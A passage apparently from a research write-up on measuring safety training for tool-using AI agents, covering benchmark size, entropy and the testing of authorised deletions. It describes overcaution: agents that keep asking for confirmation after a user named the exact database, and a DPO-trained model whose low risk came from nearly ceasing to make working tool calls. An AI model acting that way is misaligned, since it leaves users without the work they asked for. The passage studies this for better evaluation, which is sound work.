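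Ordinary safety benchmarks are too small to replace this measurement. If a model has no failures in 1,000 independent cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. Rollouts in constructed situations are still worth running because they can reveal ways of destroying data that are missing from the list of commands.

Entropy helps detect squeezing only if the developer measures it at the relevant decisions. In the running example, it falls from 0.75 to 0.13 after four unpaired drops, but an average over all the tokens in a long session would barely change. The probabilities of the individual safe actions are more informative than entropy, because the agent that almost always asks the user also has low entropy.

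The task score and the safety score should come from the same agent, ideally compared with a run that uses $\lambda = 0$ and the same amount of training. DPO gave Qwen3-14B the lowest risk in the RUBAS comparison, but only because the model had almost stopped making working tool calls.

Harmless actions that resemble the catastrophe should be tested separately. A user may ask the agent to delete a temporary database it created a minute earlier, and the correct command may be almost identical to the recorded one. In an experiment by Loye and colleagues, removing the part of the reward for correct tool inputs raised the safety score from 84.1% to 90.3% but lowered the tool-call score from 79.5 to 75.7. They also describe a request to "clear unnecessary files", where most of the other methods deleted files and the RUBAS agent asked for confirmation. Asking was sensible because the request was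 ambiguous, but an agent that asked again after the user had named the exact database would be failing at its job. Both the test set and the good examples in training should therefore include authorised deletions.
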